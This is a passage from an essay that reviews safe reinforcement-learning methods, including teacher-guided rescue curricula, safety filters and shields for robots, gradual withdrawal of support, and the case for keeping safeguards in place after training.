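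The last grid contained a box that the agent could push into a corner but not get back out. Frye and Feige generated 50 mazes that the agent could solve only by moving a box. They parented it in none, 20 or 40 of these and then counted the answers it needed to master ten others. The more mazes it had been parented in, the fewer answers it needed, so it had learned something more general than a set of routes.

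The parent in all of these experiments was a program that knew the true reward and calculated its answers exactly. Frye and Feige say that later tests should drop the assumption of perfect feedback. A person who had to give 4,000 answers would tire and become less consistent. They also attribute the method's success to people being able to solve these problems themselves, so the method still needs a parent who understands the dangers.

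### An instructor that knows only how to rescue

Four years after SafeMDP, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) introduced a teacher that needs to know much less. The paper compares the learner to a child learning to ride a bicycle, first with training wheels, then with an adult running behind, then with knee and elbow guards. The adult doesn't have to know how to ride, and moves the child to the next stage after seeing how well she copes with the current one.

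The automatic instructor has a fixed library of rescues, each consisting of a set of trigger states and a rule for where to put the learner when it enters one. Running the instructor doesn't require knowledge of the learner's reward, how to do the task or how the environment works, although whoever designs the rescues may need some local knowledge of how things move. If the learner can't reach an unsafe state without first entering a trigger state, it can't commit a violation in training.

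A rescue does not reduce the learner's reward, but the algorithm penalises the learner if it exceeds a limit on how many rescues it may need. This limit also helps determine when the rescues can stop. Suppose a net catches the cleaning robot at the edge of the stairwell, and the designer accepts a fall on 2% of trips. Until the first rescue, a trip with the net is the same as a trip without it. A robot that needs the net on at most 2% of trips will therefore fall on at most 2% of trips once the net is gone, provided its policy and the room stay the same.

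The designer needs about 150 trips in a row without a rescue to be 95% confident that the learner needs rescuing on fewer than 2% of trips, and about three million to be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million.

The instructor learns which rescues to offer, and when, by teaching one student after another. It moves a student to the next kind of rescue when the student's reward is high enough and its rate of rescues is low enough. After each student finishes, the instructor adjusts those thresholds and the order of the rescues based on how well that student performed.

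In Frozen Lake, a student crosses a map of 100 cells to reach a goal, and one move in five slips sideways. A soft rescue returns the student to its position one step earlier, and a hard rescue returns it to the start. The instructor trained on 30 students before Turchetta and colleagues tested its curriculum on new students.

| Rescues | Success rate when left alone | Falls per student in training |
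|---|---|---|
| Learned curriculum | 96% | 0 |
| Soft, one cell from the water | 85% | 0 |
| Soft, up to two cells from the water | 83% | 0 |
| Hard | 0% | 0 |
| Curriculum method from earlier work | 57% | 0 |
| None | 77% | 3,076 |

Hard rescues alone stopped students from exploring far enough to find the goal. With soft rescues alone, students found the goal but then stopped improving, because the rescues let them recover from mistakes that would otherwise be final. The learned curriculum began with soft rescues and switched to hard ones.

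The second task was to land a spacecraft on a flat pad amid rugged ground that the craft couldn't sense. The rescues used a funnel-shaped boundary above the pad and did not guarantee safety.

| Rescues | Successful landings when left alone | Failures per student in training |
|---|---|---|
| Learned curriculum | 89% | 1.7 |
| Narrow funnel | 73% | 0.9 |
| Wide funnel | 79% | 3.5 |
| None | 89% | 1,251 |

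The same curriculum worked for students with noisy sensors or a simpler network. These students landed successfully slightly less often than students trained without rescues, but they failed only two or three times during training instead of well over a thousand.

These are large reductions, but the counts cover only training. Turchetta and colleagues scored each curriculum by testing its students without rescues, although their framework also allows protected tests. A student from a poor early curriculum could fail an unprotected test without adding to the counts. In one set of results, students who had completed the learned curriculum still failed about one landing in ten, which would be far too many for a real spacecraft.

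### Learners that never saw the danger

One objection is that a learner protected from every danger never learns to judge it. The students who stopped improving under soft rescues are a mild example. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports a much worse one. They trained teams of robots behind a *safety filter*, a program that, like a shield, corrects any proposed move that could lead to a collision. When they removed the filter, robots trained with a standard algorithm collided in 98% of episodes.

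Gadipudi and colleagues give two reasons. When the filter changes an unsafe action into a safe one, the algorithm credits the unsafe action with the safe result. The filter also keeps robots from getting close to a collision, so they never practise recovering from near-collisions.

Their remedy addresses both problems by training the policy on the moves the robots actually made, rather than the ones they proposed, and on invented near-collisions, for which the filter supplies the right answer without any robot having to move. After this training, policies that relied on what each robot could sense nearby had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes without the filter, which suggests a risk below about 0.17% per episode in those scenes. Policies that were given a view of the whole scene had collisions in up to 8.3% of episodes in the most crowded setting.

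A learner can therefore learn about danger partly from invented examples, as children do from stories. But someone has to think of the examples. The paper's bound on the chance of a collision assumes the invented situations cover those the robots will meet, so the bound doesn't apply to a danger nobody imagined.

### Letting go by degrees

Defenders of parenting can reply that good parents expose children to danger gradually. In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) did this with a humanoid robot 56 cm tall, which they hung from a robot arm by four elastic ropes while it practised walking on a treadmill. They lowered the arm by two centimetres over 50,000 steps, until it gave almost no support, but the arm still lifted the humanoid whenever the humanoid tipped too far. After 20 minutes of practice, the humanoid walked about twice as fast as it had with the policy it brought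 from simulation. In a second task, learning to swing, they sometimes had the arm work against the motion.

Experiments in which a teacher's help never fades suggest why it should. *Knowledge Transfer from Simple to Complex* (2024) describes a driving agent whose teacher never reduced its interventions. The agent had few collisions throughout training, but ended with a lower return than three other versions that each lacked a different component. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, a robot that kept receiving automatic interventions performed best after about 19,500 steps and then got worse. The paper attributes the decline to over-reliance on corrections and to false alarms that triggered needless ones.

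The parent can base its gradual withdrawal on the learner's record. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) raises the threshold for intervening when the student has recently needed fewer interventions than a target rate. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) uses rules of thumb to adjust a safety budget during training, so it needs no earlier generation of students. But a recent record covers only the dangers the learner has recently met, and the Pong agents in the Atari experiments sometimes forgot what they had learned to avoid.

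It also matters which kind of protection is gradually withdrawn. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes switching a shield off gradually by applying it only with some probability. The paper recommends this for overcautious shields, where entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not critical. A stairwell net that is in place 99% of the time still misses one fall in a hundred. The humanoid's arm reduced its support but kept catching falls, which is the better choice when one fall could end the learning.

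### Whether to let go at all

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) states that a designer may discard a shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy, or keep it as a monitor if the policy has no safety guarantee. Discarding it is risky because a policy that does well behind a filter can do very badly without one, as with the robots that collided in 98% of episodes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) reduces this risk by penalising the agent for every action the teacher overrides, and gives guarantees that still hold after the teacher has gone.

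*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) takes the opposite approach, keeping the same filter in training and in use. The policy learns strategies that the filter rarely needs to correct.

Keeping the central filter takes computing time and requires knowing every robot's position and intended move. For a team of 20 robots, Gadipudi and colleagues measured 16.9 milliseconds per decision for the filter, a third of the time available, while their learned policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot. Some protection can't leave the laboratory, such as a motion-capture system that prevents collisions. But when a safeguard uses few resources and can stay in place, like a net under a stairwell, a designer has little reason to remove it just because the robot has stopped falling in.
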